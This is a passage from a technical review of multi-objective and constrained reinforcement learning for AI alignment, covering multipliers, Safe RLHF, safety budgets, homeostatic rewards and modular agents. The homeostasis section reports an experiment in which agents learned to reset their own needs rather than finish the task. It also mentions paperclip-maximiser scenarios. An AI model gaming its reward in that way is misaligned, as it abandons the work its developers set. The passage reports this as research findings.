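When the violation is shrinking, the last term is negative and slows the multiplier before it overshoots. The experiment used η = 0.3 and ω = 12. If the violation fell from 0.40 to 0.39 in one step, the ordinary term would add 0.117 to λ and the damping term would subtract 0.12, so λ would hardly change. With these settings, x reached arcsin ε within 1,000 steps at every limit tested from 0.1 to 0.8. The multiplier settled at λ*, the same coefficient that sends the optimiser to the wrong end when fixed. The method therefore succeeds because λ changes with the violation during optimisation, not because it finds a better coefficient.

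Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) explain why damping helps in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*. Adding up the damping terms over many steps cancels all but the latest violation, so λ is a slowly accumulated part plus ωv_t. This last part has the same effect on x as a squared penalty, (ω/2)v². In the cosine problem with ε = 0.5, the dome has a downward curvature of 1.155 at x*, and the squared penalty adds an upward curvature of 0.75ω, so any ω above about 1.54 turns the top of the dome into a local minimum.

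They prove that the damped method and the augmented Lagrangian, which adds an explicit squared penalty, take identical steps when the constraint is an equality. For upper limits such as sin x ≤ ε, the two methods converge to the same set of solutions. The proof covers training that takes a single gradient step on the model for each multiplier update. Raising ω reduces oscillation, but setting it too high makes the optimisation problem badly conditioned, which tends to slow progress.

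The fixed weighted sum fails on the cosine problem, but a squared penalty with a fixed coefficient nearly solves it. Minimising cos x + 50·max(0, sin x − 0.5)² gives a harm of about 0.506, just over the limit of 0.5. Ramirez and colleagues exclude penalties of this kind from their criticism because these penalties act on the violation and not on the harm itself.

### Finding a coefficient when one exists

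In many problems a suitable coefficient exists but is hard to find. Ramirez and colleagues tested this on a simple classification task with 400 points, half in class 0. They required the model's average predicted probability of class 0 to be at least 70 per cent, which forces it to give up some accuracy. They then tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, both as penalty coefficients and as step sizes for the multiplier.

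| | Fixed coefficient | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Settings that reached the 70% target | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Average probability of class 0 | 54% at c = 1, 75% at c = 2.15 | 70% |
| Accuracy of the closest model that met the requirement | 74% | 84% |

The multiplier failed only with the five smallest step sizes, which didn't let it rise far enough before training ended. In the successful runs it settled at about 1.83, which lies between two coefficients on the grid. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a coefficient that worked. The undamped multiplier converged on this task, which suggests that a fixed c of 1.83 would also have reached the target. The difference in accuracy also partly reflects the spacing of the grid, since the model with 74 per cent accuracy overshot the target by five points. The experiment is good evidence that step sizes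 are easier to choose than coefficients, but it doesn't show that a fixed sum could not reach the target.

Another test trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with no more than half of its weights active. Finding a penalty coefficient that came within one percentage point of this limit took seven complete training runs, whereas Ramirez and colleagues cite earlier work in which a constrained method needed one. Training accuracy was at least 99.96 per cent in all seven penalty runs, so a badly chosen coefficient added search time but barely affected training accuracy. The multiplier added about 5 per cent to training time on the first task and under 2 per cent on this one.

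Ramirez and colleagues also argue that explicit limits improve accountability. A limit such as "at most 1 per cent of replies may be unsafe" can be checked after training, and anyone who relaxes it has to change a stated number. Lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes the requirement too, but can look like routine tuning.

They concede that penalties may suit soft preferences and rough proxies with no obvious threshold. For example, a developer who wants shorter replies may have no length in mind at which a reply becomes unacceptable. They also concede that the Lagrangian method may oscillate, that noisy estimates from small batches of data make the multiplier fluctuate, and that a system may meet a limit during training but break it in use. Fixed penalties also have this last problem.

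### Safe RLHF and its successors

*Safe RLHF* brought the Lagrangian method to the training of language models in 2023. Its best-known result is a fall in the share of harmful replies on a test set, from 53.08 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model called Alpaca to 2.45 per cent after three rounds of training. Each round also used new preference data, and from the second round onwards researchers tried to provoke harmful replies, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from the multiplier.

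In a more useful comparison, Dai and colleagues replaced the multiplier with a fixed coefficient, ν. They trained the assistant on the reward score minus ν times the cost score, with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100, and used GPT-4 to compare each assistant's replies with Alpaca's. The two lowest and three highest weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still gained less than the adaptive multiplier.

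This comparison changes the rule but keeps the separate reward and cost models, which suggests that having two models was not enough. It is weaker evidence that no fixed coefficient could have matched the multiplier, because the seven values tested leave wide gaps. A run with the coefficient fixed at the multiplier's final value would help separate the benefit of adapting during training from the benefit of ending at a good value.

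Dai and colleagues also found a benefit from separate labels. Annotators agreed with one another 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety, but only 61.7 per cent when they had to give one overall preference. An assistant trained on the overall preferences became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than that of the *Safe RLHF* assistant. The two assistants differed in both labels and training rule, so the gap in harmlessness can't be attributed to the multiplier alone.

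*Safe RLHF* limits the average cost of replies. Dai and colleagues first required every reply to have a cost of zero or less, but relaxed this because the stricter condition is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. An average can hide serious failures. If nine replies each have a cost of −1 and a tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1 and the assistant passes. The limit also depends on the cost model, which told safe replies from unsafe ones with about 96 per cent accuracy in the first round and 85 per cent in the later two.

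The case against fixed coefficients is also weaker when the constraint limits average cost. Suppose training could choose any probability distribution over replies. The average reward and average cost are linear in those probabilities. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* includes in its problem statement, is convex in them. If some distribution stays strictly within the limit, a fixed coefficient exists that gives the weighted sum the same best solution as the constrained problem.

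For example, suppose a starting model replies dangerously half the time and refuses otherwise. A dangerous reply has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, while a refusal scores 0 on both. Training maximises reward minus the drift penalty, with β = 1, and the developer wants at most 10 per cent of replies to be dangerous. Under a fixed weighted sum with cost coefficient c, an ideal optimiser would produce dangerous replies and refusals in the ratio e^(1−c). It would meet the 10 per cent limit exactly when this ratio is 1/9, which gives c ≈ 3.2.

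The cosine problem changes in the same way if the assistant may choose x at random. Choosing x = 0 half the time and x = π/2 otherwise gives an average harm of 0.5 and an average helpfulness loss of 0.5, below the 0.866 at x*. But half the answers then have the maximum harm, so this doesn't help a developer who wants every answer to stay within the limit. A real language model also can't represent every distribution, and its loss isn't convex in its parameters. The mathematics shows that a good coefficient exists for an ideal model, but not that training with it will find the right behaviour or that the developer will know what the coefficient is.

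Later methods address different weaknesses of *Safe RLHF*. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that training three models, the assistant and its two judges, takes a lot of memory and computing power. It combines multiplier updates with direct preference optimisation, which trains the assistant on preference pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses stability. Developers normally deploy the final version of a model, which may exceed the limit if training oscillates around it and only the average of all versions is safe. The method damps the updates of both the model and the multiplier.

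Other successors also address the weakness of limiting only the average cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes HC-RLHF, which requires the limit to hold with high statistical confidence, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. The cosine example shows that a fixed coefficient can be adequate if the penalty has the right shape.

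None of this requires the assistant itself to have separate parts. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a related algorithm on the small language model Pythia-70m. Separate models supply the reward and cost, but the policy trains on one combined objective.

### Applying the rule to averages or to outcomes

A minimum or a threshold departs further from a weighted sum than a multiplier does, because a multiplier still produces a weighted sum at every step. Steven Byrnes, who proposed the value heads described earlier, put a sceptical question about such rules to Ben Smith, Roland Pihlakas and Robert Klassert, who advocate multi-objective learning for AI safety. If a system computes a vector of values V and combines them with a rule S, isn't it simply doing single-objective learning with S(V) as the objective? Smith replied that he wouldn't describe it that way, because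 their system combines the values when it chooses an action, not when it receives a reward.

Whether this timing matters depends on the rule. With a fixed sum it makes no difference, for the same reason that separate value heads add up to a single one. With a minimum it can reverse the choice. Let each reply have a helpfulness score and a safety score, and compare two policies:

| Policy | Scores (helpfulness, safety) | Minimum of the averages | Average of the minimums |
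|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | (1, 0) or (0, 1), equally likely | 0.5 | 0 |
| Steady | always (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The erratic assistant's average scores are 0.5 and 0.5, so it wins if the developer averages each score before taking the minimum. But each of its replies is either dangerous or useless, so it loses if the developer takes the minimum for each reply before averaging. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley call the first criterion the scalarised expected return and the second the expected scalarised return in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*. An assistant that should be safe every time needs the second. The first could suit a problem where good and bad outcomes offset each other, such as sharing a machine between two teams over many days.

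So Byrnes is right that S(V) is a single number, and in that sense a single objective. But when S is a minimum applied to averages, no ordinary reward can reproduce it. Under any ordinary reward, an agent that flips a coin between two policies at the start of each task earns the average of what the two policies earn, so it can never do better than both. Under the minimum of the averages, always scoring (1, 0) and always scoring (0, 1) are each worth 0, but flipping a coin between them is worth 0.5.

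When the developer applies the rule to each outcome, an equivalent reward does exist. The developer can wait until the task is over, apply the rule to the final scores and give the agent the result as its reward. OpenAI's reward, which multiplies helpfulness and safety scores, works this way. Byrnes's description fits this case, and a single value head can learn to predict that reward.

Vamplew and colleagues identify two drawbacks of this approach in longer tasks. First, the reward arrives only at the end, because an objective that has reached its threshold may later fall below it, and such a sparse signal slows learning. Second, the agent must remember what it has earned. Suppose it makes two choices, each earning 1 on either objective A or objective B, and its final reward is the smaller of the two totals. It should take one of each, so the right second choice depends on the first. To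 learn this reliably, the agent needs the running totals as part of its input. This requirement is related to the internal states, including multipliers, discussed in the next section.

An agent that applies the rule at the moment of choice still needs to remember what it has earned. If it has already earned 1 on A, the future values are (1, 0) for choosing A again and (0, 1) for choosing B. The minimum is 0 for both, so the agent is indifferent between them, even though only B would complete the task. If it adds its running totals before applying the rule, the options become (2, 0) and (1, 1), and it chooses B.

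### Whether scalar reward is enough

The same issue underlies a wider dispute about artificial general intelligence. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising a scalar reward, meaning a single number, is sufficient to explain intelligence and all its associated abilities. They argue that even a simple reward can produce wide-ranging intelligence in a rich enough environment. For example, an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might have to learn about tides, build tools and persuade people to help. They consider methods for multiple objectives specialised, arguing that a scalar reward can already represent weighted combinations of objectives.

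Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that this concession exposes the problem. Weighted combinations miss solutions on non-convex parts of the Pareto front, as in the cosine example. They also can't represent every strict ordering of priorities, in which no gain in helpfulness can compensate for a loss of safety. The paper also reversed the claim about generality. A scalar is a vector with one entry, so methods for vectors cover the scalar case, but not vice versa.

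Each side's claim to generality is reasonable under its own definition of the problem. If a reward may depend on everything the agent has done, a scalar reward can represent any utility that depends on each outcome. Vector methods formally include scalar ones, but this doesn't show that intelligent agents need more than one reward. Sutton's view was firmer than the one in the published paper. Vamplew and colleagues recall him telling them in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

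Animals are evidence for both positions. Evolution selects for reproductive fitness alone, yet it has produced animals with separate drives for food, water, social contact and relief from pain. Vamplew and colleagues cite these drives as evidence that intelligence works with several objectives. A supporter of Silver and colleagues could reply that a single measure of success was enough to create the drives. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent trained on a scalar reward might develop its own internal rewards, but they think it more practical to build in the objectives designers already know.

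Vamplew and colleagues base their practical case more on safety and flexibility than on whether intelligence could emerge. They compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a very capable agent harms humanity by pursuing a trivial goal. In a short 2023 summary, also titled *Scalar Reward is Not Enough*, they argue that scalar rewards would be insufficient for AGI aligned with human interests even if they were enough to create AGI. Their flexibility argument is that an agent should adapt quickly when people's priorities change. This argument relies on the separate value estimates described earlier and doesn't need a non-linear rule.

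A commenter on a forum post by Vamplew and colleagues asked what multi-objective learning offered beyond the obvious consequences of splitting a reward into several channels. The researchers answered that a single reward covering everything alignment requires would be hard to specify, that the best trade-off might be hard or impossible to learn from it, and that the agent couldn't adjust to new values. Addressing the second problem takes a different rule for combining the channels as well as more channels. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that multi-objective methods usually need more computation and are less developed.

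### What an ordinary reward can express

Two theoretical papers give precise limits for Markov rewards, the kind that standard reinforcement learning assumes. These rewards depend only on the agent's current situation and action (and in some versions the next situation), not on its history.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask whether a Markov reward can convey what a designer wants. Two of the group, Singh and Precup, also co-wrote *Reward is enough*. A designer might specify a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of individual sequences of events. The paper proves that Markov rewards can express many tasks of each type, but not all of them.

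For example, suppose an agent makes two choices, each A or B, and a sequence is acceptable if both choices match. The agent's situation at the second choice doesn't record the first. Let the rewards be a₁ or b₁ for the first choice and a₂ or b₂ for the second. The acceptable sequences earn a₁ + a₂ and b₁ + b₂, while the unacceptable ones earn a₁ + b₂ and b₁ + a₂. Both pairs have the same total, so the acceptable sequences can't both earn more than both unacceptable ones.

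The difficulty disappears if the situation records the first choice, because the second reward can then depend on whether the two match. A language model's situation normally includes all the text so far, so this limit matters less for an assistant writing a single reply. Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that construct a suitable Markov reward for a given task and environment, or show that none exists.

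Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study rules that take several reward functions and rank all policies by their expected totals on each one. Their main theorem is that if any single Markov reward produces the same ranking as such a rule, then so does a weighted sum of the original rewards. A rule whose ranking no weighted sum matches therefore can't be replaced by a single Markov reward in the same environment.

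This rules out, apart from degenerate cases, each of the alternatives they examine:

- maximising the worst of the totals
- counting how many totals reach their thresholds
- maximising one total after another has reached a threshold
- following a strict order of priority, where a lower objective matters only when the higher ones tie

In the degenerate cases, the rule makes no difference. For instance, if one reward is always the lowest, maximising the minimum is the same as maximising that reward.

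The theorem is consistent with the earlier finding that an ideal language model can meet a limit on average harm with the right fixed coefficient, because the theorem is about the ranking of all policies and not only the best one. A fixed weighted sum can have the same best policy as a constraint and still rank imperfect policies differently. Suppose the limit on harm is 0.1. One assistant has helpfulness 0.9 and harm 0.2, and another has helpfulness 0.4 and harm 0.1. The constraint ranks the second higher because the first exceeds the limit. With a coefficient of 2 on harm, the weighted sum gives 0.5 for the first and 0.2 for the second, so it ranks the first higher.

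Skalse and Abate acknowledge that much depends on this choice. If the designer only wants one particular policy to be optimal, some Markov reward will do it, as long as the policy always takes the same action in the same situation. Giving a reward of 1 for each action the policy would take is enough. They care about the full ranking because training in a complex environment rarely reaches the optimum, so the reward also has to rank sensibly the flawed policies that training produces. This describes language-model training well, and it is also why the theorem doesn't by itself show that a carefully tuned penalty must give a bad assistant.

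### Two heads and a fixed sum

All of these limits depend on how the scores are combined, whatever network computes them. Suppose one head predicts cos x perfectly and another predicts sin x perfectly. If the system then chooses x to minimise the first output plus c times the second, it still ends up at 0 or π/2, so the extra head does not change which answers the sum can reach.

A different rule may need some separation, but often less than a full set of separate heads or policies:

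| Rule | What has to stay separate |
|---|---|
| Fixed weighted sum | Nothing, once the weights are known |
| Minimum or product for each finished reply | The scores for that reply, until the rule combines them |
| Limit on average harm, with a multiplier | A measurement of harm throughout training |
| Minimum of expected values, applied when choosing | The expected values, at every choice |

A developer who collects only one overall preference per pair of replies can't run the multiplier update, because they have no separate harm score to compare with the limit. With separate scores, the same update can train an assistant with one trunk and one output head.

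Separate value heads can still help a system that updates λ throughout training, because they don't have to relearn their values each time λ changes. This could make the policy updates more accurate, though the constraint would still determine the optimum.

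## Agents with a separate internal state for each need

The multiplier in *Safe RLHF* changes during training but has no role after deployment. An agent can also keep updating such a number as it works. The number is then an internal state, a variable that describes the agent's own circumstances and is an input to its policy. Examples include battery level, the unspent part of a safety budget, and the current value of a multiplier. Two robots at the same junction can then act differently because one's battery is full and the other's is nearly flat.

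A penalty with a fixed weight can't by itself make an agent's behavior depend on its current need. Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of 1 for each parcel it delivers and a penalty of 50 if its battery runs out. If the robot has no memory and no battery reading, it can't tell one arrival at the charger from another. Whatever the size of the penalty, it must stop there every time, never, or at random with a fixed probability. If it gets a battery reading as an input, it can learn to stop only when the charge is low, with the same penalty of 50 and still only one network and one reward.

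Adding an internal state is therefore different from giving each need its own learner. Methods from constrained reinforcement learning add the state but keep a single policy. Some work inspired by animal drives also adds separate learners, which makes it harder to tell which change helped.

### Two duties and a record of the shortfall

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) uses a monitoring task that no fixed weighting of rewards can specify. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base.

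In a simplified version, a security robot chooses each hour between the base, gate 1 and gate 2. It scores 1 for an hour at the base, w₁ for an hour at gate 1 and w₂ for an hour at gate 2. The right schedule gives each place a third of the time. But unless both weights are exactly 1, the highest-scoring schedule leaves out at least one place. With weights of 0.9 and 0.8 the robot never leaves the base, and with weights of 1.2 and 1.1 it never leaves gate 1. If both weights are 1, every schedule scores the same, so the reward doesn't favor the right one.

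Now the weights are multipliers that the robot updates after each hour. A gate's multiplier falls by 0.2 if the robot was there and rises by 0.1 if it was not. This is the usual multiplier update with a target of 1/3 and a step size of 0.3. The robot goes to the gate with the larger multiplier if that multiplier is above 1, and otherwise goes to the base.

| Hour | Multiplier for gate 1 | Multiplier for gate 2 | Choice |
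|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.95 | Gate 1 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 1.05 | Gate 2 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.85 | Base |
| 4 | 1.05 | 0.95 | Gate 1 |

The cycle repeats every three hours and gives each place a third of the time. If a multiplier starts at zero and then stays above it, it equals the step size times the total shortfall so far. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore interpret the multipliers as a memory of how far the agent has neglected each duty.

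In their own version, the agent must leave the base on the step after it arrives, and from a region it can only stay or return to the base. Fixed weights fail in the same way. A memoryless agent can do the task only by acting at random, and if it flips a fair coin at every step, it spends a third of its time in each place. Constrained problems often require randomness, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning problem always has at least one best policy that involves none.

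The claim that no fixed weighting can solve such tasks needs a qualification. With both weights at 1, the coin-flipping policy ties for best with all the others, and a small bonus for randomness would break the tie. Since every place would earn the same, the agent would maximise the bonus by flipping a fair coin at every step, which is the correct policy. The drift penalty did much the same in the earlier example of an assistant with a 10 per cent limit on dangerous replies.

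Calvo-Fullana and colleagues train one policy on randomly drawn multipliers, teaching it to maximise the weighted reward for whatever multipliers it receives. The multiplier updates run only during deployment. They prove that the agent's long-run averages meet the requirements with probability one, provided that some policy meets every requirement with room to spare and some technical conditions hold. The main objective falls short of its best possible value by an amount that shrinks as the step size does.

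The multiplier has to stay in the deployed system. If the developer froze it at its final value, the agent would settle into one of the extreme policies, such as never leaving region 1. The policy also responds late if it doesn't take the multiplier as an input and the two are trained together, as in *Safe RLHF*. In one run of that method, the multiplier for region 1 passed the switching point at about iteration 382,000, but the policy didn't change until about iteration 390,000 because it had to relearn what to do. A policy that takes the multiplier as an input can switch at once. The developer could do without a live multiplier by averaging all the policies from training, but this is hard with neural networks because averaging their parameters doesn't average their behaviour.

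In a larger test, the agent had to spend 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions of a 10 × 10 area. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. The agent had a single policy with no separate module for each region, so the extra inputs were enough to meet the requirements.

### A safety budget that the agent can see

A limit on average harm still allows occasional disasters, just as a long-run average allows long stretches in which a need is neglected. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) use an internal state to enforce a limit on every run. The agent starts with a safety budget d, and each unsafe step subtracts an amount that depends on how unsafe it is. The policy takes the remaining budget, z, as an input. While z is zero or more, the agent receives the ordinary penalty for the task. Once z falls below zero, it receives a large fixed penalty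 n at every step instead.

For example, a robot might have a budget of 10 and a shortcut through a crowded corridor that uses 4 of it per trip. It can take the shortcut twice, but the third time it has only 2 left and should go the long way round. A memoryless robot can't distinguish the third visit from the first unless it can read its remaining budget.

The penalty n is fixed, so the method doesn't need an adaptive multiplier. Sootla and colleagues put the budget and the penalty in a wrapper around the environment, and ordinary algorithms then run almost unchanged. They prove that if n is infinite and some policy has a finite expected cost, the best policy stays within the budget with probability one. In practice n must be finite. On a double-pendulum task, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high safety costs. Some of these runs reappeared at values of 10,000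 and 100,000, which they attribute to numerical problems.

They also removed each part in turn. Without the penalty, the agent behaved much like one trained with no safety limit, so the budget reading alone didn't make it careful. Without the budget reading, the agent became too cautious on the double pendulum, leaving much of its budget unused and doing much worse at the task. On a simpler pendulum task, removing the reading hardly mattered. Every run there began in nearly the same position, so the remaining budget at any given point was similar across runs and the reading added little information.

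On the double pendulum, two standard methods that limit the average cost met their limit by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others, but many individual runs far exceeded it. The budget method performed best overall. It was less successful in Safety Gym, a set of harder robot-navigation tasks, where a few runs still exceeded the limit and a few others did badly at the task.

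An operator can change the budget without retraining because it is only the starting value of an input. Agents trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well with budgets of 40 and 80 as agents trained for those budgets, apart from a few runs that exceeded the budget. Training with budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100 kept agents within their limits more reliably. Byrnes wanted this kind of adjustment from separate value heads, but here a single policy provides it. However, each constraint adds a dimension to the state, which may slow learning, and the method does not prevent violations during training.

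Later work keeps the added state and changes the penalty. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the cost so far to the inputs of two ordinary algorithms and reports that they beat leading constrained methods on reward, meeting the limits, or both. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) replaces the infinite penalty with the change in a smooth function of the safety state. This keeps the penalty at each step bounded, which allows the method to limit both the lost reward and the total violation.

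### Needs with a target level

Animals face a version of the two-duties problem with food, water and warmth. Each need has a set point, a level that the body tries to maintain, and both a shortage and an excess are harmful. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turn this into a reward. Let h be the list of current levels and let the drive D(h) measure how far they are from their set points. The reward at step t is the reduction in drive:

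r_t = D(h_t) − D(h_{t+1})

Drinking earns a reward when the agent is short of water and a negative one when it has had too much. Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking these rewards is equivalent to keeping the body stable.

Roland Pihlakas, one of the advocates of multi-objective learning mentioned earlier, argues that AI systems should have objectives of this kind. He says that maximising one need without limit neglects everything else and harms even that need, as when someone never stops drinking water. An agent with a set point gains nothing by going beyond it. If the drive is the sum of squared deviations, the agent also has a reason to attend to the need furthest from its set point. With deviations of 3 and 1, the drive is 10. Reducing the larger deviation by 1 lowers the drive to 5, whereas reducing the smaller one by 1 lowers it only to 9.

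An agent could still pursue one target to extremes without neglecting the others. For example, it might build a second agent to guard its 100 paperclips at any cost, then turn to its other needs. Pihlakas accepts that this could happen and treats homeostasis as necessary but not sufficient for a safe agent.

Pihlakas and Pyykkö have proposed grid-world benchmarks for bounded objectives. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) ran a related test of whether a bounded reward is safe from exploitation. The agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. Its needs to see new views, pick up objects and open doors grew over time, and one network received the levels of all three. Each step's reward for relieving these needs is the drop in drive since the previous step, so the intermediate values cancel and the rewards can never add up to more than the starting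 drive of 0.75.

Metoyer then gave the agent an extra action that reset all its needs to zero. The agent learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs with this action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. It learned another task in none of 20 runs with the action and all 20 without it. In one setting, an agent with only the task reward succeeded in 11 of 20 runs, but adding a homeostatic reward that the agent could reset itself cut this to 1 of 20.

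The reward doesn't favour this failure. In a check made after the experiments, Metoyer found that in all 200 sampled layouts of each task, an agent could earn more than 0.75 by finishing and at most 0.75 without finishing. The best policy for the key-and-door task would reset its needs once or twice and still reach the goal, but the learning algorithm failed to find it. A penalty of 0.1 for each reset restored success in every run. The tasks were small and the experiments used only one learning algorithm, but they show that an agent can learn to abandon a task even when a bounded objective has removed the incentive to do so.

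### One learner for all needs or one for each

All the agents described so far had a single policy. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) tests whether giving each need its own learner helps.

The grid world had four resources, each concentrated in a different place. The agent saw the 3 × 3 patch around it and its four internal levels, one per resource. Each level started at 0.5, had a set point of 5 and fell by 0.004 per step. When the agent moved, each level rose by the amount of that resource at its new location. Resources never ran out, so an agent that stayed in one place would overshoot one set point while its other levels fell. Each agent had to learn within a single episode of 30,000 steps.

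Dulberg and colleagues compared two agents. The monolithic agent was a single deep Q-network, trained to reduce one drive that combined all four deviations. The modular agent had four deep Q-networks, each trained to reduce its own need's drive. To act, it added the four networks' values for each move and chose the move with the highest total. Both agents also sometimes moved at random, with a probability that started high and fell to 1 per cent.

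The modular agent did better in three ways:

- **Exploration.** The experimenters spread the fall in random movement over anything from 1 to 10,000 steps. The monolithic agent did better with longer periods of random movement. The modular agent did equally well at every setting, and with almost no random movement it matched or beat the best monolithic results.
- **Speed.** The modular agent brought its levels to their set points sooner, while the monolithic agent overshot at first and took longer to settle.
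- **Robustness.** Halfway through, the experimenters fixed one level at 20, far above anything the agents had met. The modular agent kept the other three near their set points. The monolithic agent lost control of them and didn't clearly recover.

Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module helps the others explore. When the water module's values dominate and take the agent to a new corner, the food module learns about a place that its own values would not have led the agent to. Metoyer found that homeostatic rewards gave a single network no exploration benefit after controlling for other explanations. That fits the idea that the benefit comes from having several learners, though the tasks and algorithms were too different for a close comparison.

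The comparison was fair in most respects. Both agents had about 1.09 million trainable parameters, with 1,024 units per hidden layer in the single network and 500 in each of the four modules. Dulberg and colleagues chose a discount factor of 0.5 because it worked best for the monolithic agent, and used the same value for the modular agent. This should favour the monolithic agent, although a low discount factor also limits the overestimation that arises when each head assumes its own best next action.

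Each module also received the same inputs as the single network, including all four internal levels. Any benefit of modularity in this experiment must therefore come from how the agents learned or what they learned to maximise, not from extra information.

The two agents maximised different quantities. Let d_i be the distance of level i from its set point. With the exponents that Dulberg and colleagues report, the monolithic drive is √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴). Each module's drive is √(d_i⁴), or d_i², so together the modules minimise d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄². The monolithic drive weights the worst need much more heavily. If one deviation is 2 and another is 1, a small reduction in the larger one lowers the monolithic drive 8 times as much as the same reduction in the smaller one, but lowers the modules' summed drive only twice as much.

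This difference could explain much of the robustness result. Suppose three levels are 1 away from their set points and the agent reduces one of these deviations to 0.9. Its reward depends on the fourth level as follows:

| | Fourth level at its set point | Fourth level fixed at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Monolithic agent | 0.102 | 0.0008 |
| Modular agent, summed over modules | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Fixing one level at 20 leaves a permanent deviation of 15, which makes up most of the sum under the square root. The monolithic agent's reward for looking after its other needs falls by a factor of more than 100, while the modules' rewards don't change. A single network would probably have trouble learning from such a weak signal, even with an ideal architecture.

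A fairer test would train the single network on the sum of the modules' rewards. If it still explored less and recovered badly, the difference would come from having separate learners. Training a modular agent and a monolithic one without the internal levels as inputs would show how much that information contributes. The work on monitoring and safety budgets suggests it contributes a great deal, since a single policy learned to balance its duties once it had the right inputs.

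The journal version, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports that modular agents have advantages in exploration and changing environments, and that they cope well as the number of needs grows. If these experiments kept the preprint's drives, adding needs would also have widened the mismatch in rewards, because with N equal deviations the modules' total drive is √N times the monolithic agent's.

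Other work separates good outcomes from bad ones instead of separating needs. Lin, Cecchi and colleagues (2019) extended Q-learning to two streams, one for positive and one for negative rewards, partly to model biases in human decisions. *On the duality of pain and pleasure processing* (2025), a preprint, also changes how values spread from one situation to another, using the maximum over next values in one system and the minimum in the other. Its modular agents outperform monolithic agents in grid worlds that change over time. A mood-like mechanism can shift the balance between the two systems.

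Suppose a fall from a cliff has a value of −10 and walking away from the edge has a value of 0. Ordinary Q-learning takes the maximum, so the edge itself has a value of 0, because a competent agent would walk away. A system that takes the minimum gives the edge a value of −10 before discounting, and places further back get negative values closer to 0. These values show how close each place is to harm, which could remain useful if the agent's goals change. But they could also lead the agent to avoid a narrow path beside the cliff that it could walk safely.

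The preprint's explanation is that separate systems let some learned values grow while others shrink, without interfering with each other. But one set of values can't follow both a maximum and a minimum, so a comparison with ordinary Q-learning changes both the learning rule and the number of systems. Testing the separation alone would require an agent with two systems that both take the maximum.

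## Conflicting gradients in a shared network

In the experiment by Dulberg and colleagues, each need had its own network, so no parameter served two needs. When objectives share a trunk, an update to its parameters that improves one objective can worsen another. Giving each objective its own head doesn't remove this gradient conflict. Several methods change how the optimiser combines the gradients, but later tests have found much less benefit than the original papers reported.

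### What reaches the trunk

As with a penalty, the trunk below a helpfulness head and a harm head learns from a weighted sum of gradients. The training software works backwards from each loss, through its head, to z, the list of numbers that the trunk outputs for a request and reply. There the two signals add up:

∂L_help/∂z + c·∂L_harm/∂z

This is one list of numbers, the same length as z, with no record of which head contributed what.

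Each head's weights affect the gradient it sends back to the trunk. If the harm head is linear with weights w, its score is w·z, and its gradient with respect to z is w times the derivative of the loss with respect to the score. Two heads with very different weights therefore push for changes to different features in z. Their gradients can still conflict in earlier layers, at parameters that help produce both features.

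A developer can isolate the trunk from the harm loss by placing a stop-gradient in front of the harm head. The stop-gradient passes z forward unchanged but treats it as a constant during backpropagation. The harm loss then trains only the harm head, and the trunk learns what it would have learned without that head. The head can therefore detect harm only from features that the trunk developed for helpfulness.

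The developer can also choose an intermediate setting, such as multiplying the gradient passed back from the harm head to the trunk by 0.1. The trunk then trains on L_help + 0.1·c·L_harm, while the head still learns from its full loss. A separate head therefore lets the developer adjust how strongly the harm loss affects the trunk without slowing the head's learning.

### Changing the gradients before adding them

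Suppose the trunk has two parameters, and the gradients are g₁ = (1, 0) for the helpfulness loss and g₂ = (−1.2, 1.6) for the harm loss. If the optimiser takes a small step against a vector d, each loss falls at a rate equal to the inner product of its gradient with d. The inner product of g₁ and g₂ is −1.2, so the objectives conflict.

The plain sum is (−0.2, 1.6). Its inner product with g₂ is 2.8, so the harm loss falls, but its inner product with g₁ is −0.2, so the helpfulness loss rises.

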